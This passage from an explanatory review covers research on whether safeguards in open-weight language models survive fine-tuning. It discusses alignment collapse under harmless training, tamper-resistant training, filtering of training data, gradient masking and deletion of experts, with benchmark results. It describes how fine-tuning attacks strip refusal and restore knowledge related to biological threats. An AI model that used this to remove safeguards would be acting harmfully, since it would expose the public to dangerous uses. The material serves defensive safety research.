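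An attacker who removes components has to find ones that refusal depends on. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal by changing any part of the model that affects the final decision, including parts that had no role in the safeguard. It is therefore much harder to protect a safeguard by guarding particular components than to attack it by removing them.

### Why training might drift into safety

It is still puzzling that harmless training should affect safety at all. If a model has 8 billion weights and safety depends on 1,000 directions among them, only about one eight-millionth of the squared length of a random change to the weights would lie along those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can start out barely moving the weights along the directions that matter and then curve towards them.

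Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero, and its safety depends only on $y$. At first, training on the new task moves only $x$, which grows at a rate of 1. As $x$ grows, training also moves $y$, at a rate of $0.1x$. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $0.05t^2$. If the loss of safety is $4y^2$, it is about $0.01t^4$, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. The loss is about 0.01 at time 1, 0.16 at time 2 and 0.81 at time 3.

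The general argument has the same two steps. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, then early in training

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

When $g$ has almost no component along the safety directions, the first term barely affects safety, but the second term can still move the weights along those directions by an amount proportional to $t^2$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$. Springer and colleagues prove this as a lower bound on the loss early in training, under these assumptions:

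1. Before fine-tuning, the model already behaves exactly as intended on the safety task. (They say a weaker condition would do.)
2. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, and the loss of safety curves sharply along them.
3. The new task's gradient is initially almost at right angles to those directions.
4. The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them.
5. Training follows the gradient smoothly and has not yet moved the weights far.

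The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these conditions, but they did not measure the bending in real models because the calculation requires too much compute. They also did not test the fourth power. Their experiments do support the concentration in the second assumption, since a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity.

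The researchers also calculated how far each completed fine-tuning run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. This score mostly separated the data sets that damaged safety from those that didn't when all the weights were trainable, but not when the updates were low-rank. Low-rank fine-tuning on two harmless data sets also left Llama 3.2 3B as safe as before, so fine-tuning doesn't always satisfy the theory's conditions.

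### Random examples also break safety

Another explanation is that retraining removes the safeguard because of a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Springer and colleagues found some support for this. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 1.1 to 1.8, while 100 examples chosen by their gradients raised it to 3.7.

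In September 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that random and gradient-selected examples broke safety to a similar degree. They used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on them. Afterward, the models answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The selected sets did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but none kept the model safe.

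This result counts against the idea that a few bad examples cause the problem. It better fits Springer and colleagues' theory, in which a harmless starting direction also gives no lasting protection. The two papers differ more on curvature. Guo and colleagues also found that safety depends on few directions, but their safety training had reduced the curvature along them by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the curvature rose again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one. The corresponding factor for a model trained on science questions was only 1.2.

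The loss of refusal may cause the sharpness to return, rather than the other way around. Guo and colleagues measured this curvature from the gradients on sample refusals, and those gradients grow whenever the model becomes less likely to produce the refusals.

Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Training on 10 safety examples also brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, though the more heavily fine-tuned model needed 50. Brief retraining had similarly brought back the repaired backdoors. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to disconnect the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse, without erasing either.

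### Training against simulated attacks

Some defenses target dangerous knowledge instead of refusal. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. A common method, RMU, usually trains only a few layers. It pushes their activations on dangerous text towards a random direction while keeping activations on ordinary text close to their original values. This disrupts the model's use of the dangerous knowledge, but much of that knowledge may remain.

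In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make such safeguards survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard. At each later step, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the safeguard holds up better after the attack. If $\theta$ is the model's weights, training minimises

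$$\lambda_1\, L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard fails in the attacked copy, and the second protects ordinary abilities. TAR trains against the point an attacker's training would reach. Path-Aware Minimization was similar but used a point partway back to the backdoored model.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used a safety loss that trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to obstruct only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. A safety loss that trained the model to make uncertain predictions about dangerous text worked throughout the simulated attack.

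The study tested Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions measure background knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm, and guessing scores 25%. The study then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks against each safeguard, each lasting 500 steps by default.

| | No defense | RMU | TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Biology, before attack** | 70.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
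| **Biology, average after attack** | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| **Chemistry, average after attack** | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| **Cybersecurity, average after attack** | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |
| **Other knowledge, biology safeguard** | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |

RMU lowered scores on other subjects only slightly, but gave almost no protection against retraining. TAR resisted retraining much better, but lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three areas. With the biology safeguard, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing on subjects unrelated to the threat.

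TAR was less successful at protecting refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten, and it protected less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not simulated.

Another approach is to let the attack succeed but make the resulting model useless. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes SEAM, a safeguard that makes a model lose ability as harmful fine-tuning removes its safety. This form of entanglement takes effect only during an attack, so in principle the developer's own version can avoid the usual drawback of entanglement and keep its abilities.

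*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in later tests, fine-tuning has generally undone tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps or fewer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed dangerous material from a model's training text. If the model never learned something, an attacker can't restore that knowledge by disabling a safeguard and has to teach it to the model.

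The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder filter used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to discard in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

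The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the unlearning methods in the same tests withstood, but the text amounted to less than a thousandth of the original training data. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

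O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but filters also discard useful material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier's precision was 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers blocked much of this, so the two defenses complemented each other, but no combination held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the answer along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, but this didn't convincingly improve on filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

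Filtering training data can only help where harm depends on specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without such knowledge, so preventing that still depends on refusal or on filters outside the model.

### Gathering dangerous knowledge in order to delete it

Separability is a weakness in a safeguard, but it helps developers remove a dangerous ability. If they can confine that ability to known parts of the model, they can delete those parts before release, leaving nothing for an attacker to switch back on.

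Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. During training, the developer chooses which weights each kind of data may change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and applied two rules:

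1. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts.
2. On some of the other articles, the reserved parts were switched off, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them.

All the remaining articles trained the whole model normally. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

They then measured how much biology training the model needed to match one that had learned the subject normally.

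| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| **RMU** | 50 | 13 million |
| **Filtering out biology** | 325 | 85 million |
| **Filtering out biology and related subjects** | 350 | 92 million |
| **Selective gradient masking** | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Retraining took about a tenth of that amount to undo RMU and about two thirds to relearn the deleted subject, which is close to teaching it from scratch.

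Masking is also less sensitive to labelling mistakes than filtering is. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise, unlabelled articles on the same subject tend to change them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where the aim was to delete the Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million.

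The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error, not performance on dangerous tasks, and they expect these models to still be able to use information supplied in a prompt. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. It uses separate modules for different subjects, so a developer can train a model once and give different users different sets of abilities.

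### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

These methods have to start before the model learns the dangerous material. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge that a finished model already has. Their method, REX, adds eight new subnetworks, or experts, to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model. The new experts are copies of existing ones that are used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Further training sends dangerous text mainly to the new experts and teaches the original ones to work without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

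The effect depended on which experts were deleted. In one model, before the RMU step, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

But much of the knowledge remained outside the deleted experts. On Qwen3.5, deleting them lowered the biology score from 83.2% to only 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. The same RMU step without REX lowered the score to 41.6%. The advantage of moving the knowledge before applying RMU became clearer after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed.

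| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **RMU only, before fine-tuning** | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| **RMU only, after fine-tuning** | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| **REX, before fine-tuning** | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| **REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning** | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| **REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning** | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the developer puts the dangerous experts back, fine-tunes the full model and deletes them again before release. Those experts absorb much of the knowledge that would otherwise return. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them, so the row above is closer to what that person could recover. In that row, Qwen3.5 regained about 60% of its lost score, compared with about 90% for RMU alone. A carefully chosen local deletion was more durable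 than RMU but far from permanent, even though the fine-tuning data was harmless. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on dangerous material.

Deleting the biology experts and applying RMU also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4 to 6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, so some useful biology knowledge was lost along with the dangerous knowledge.
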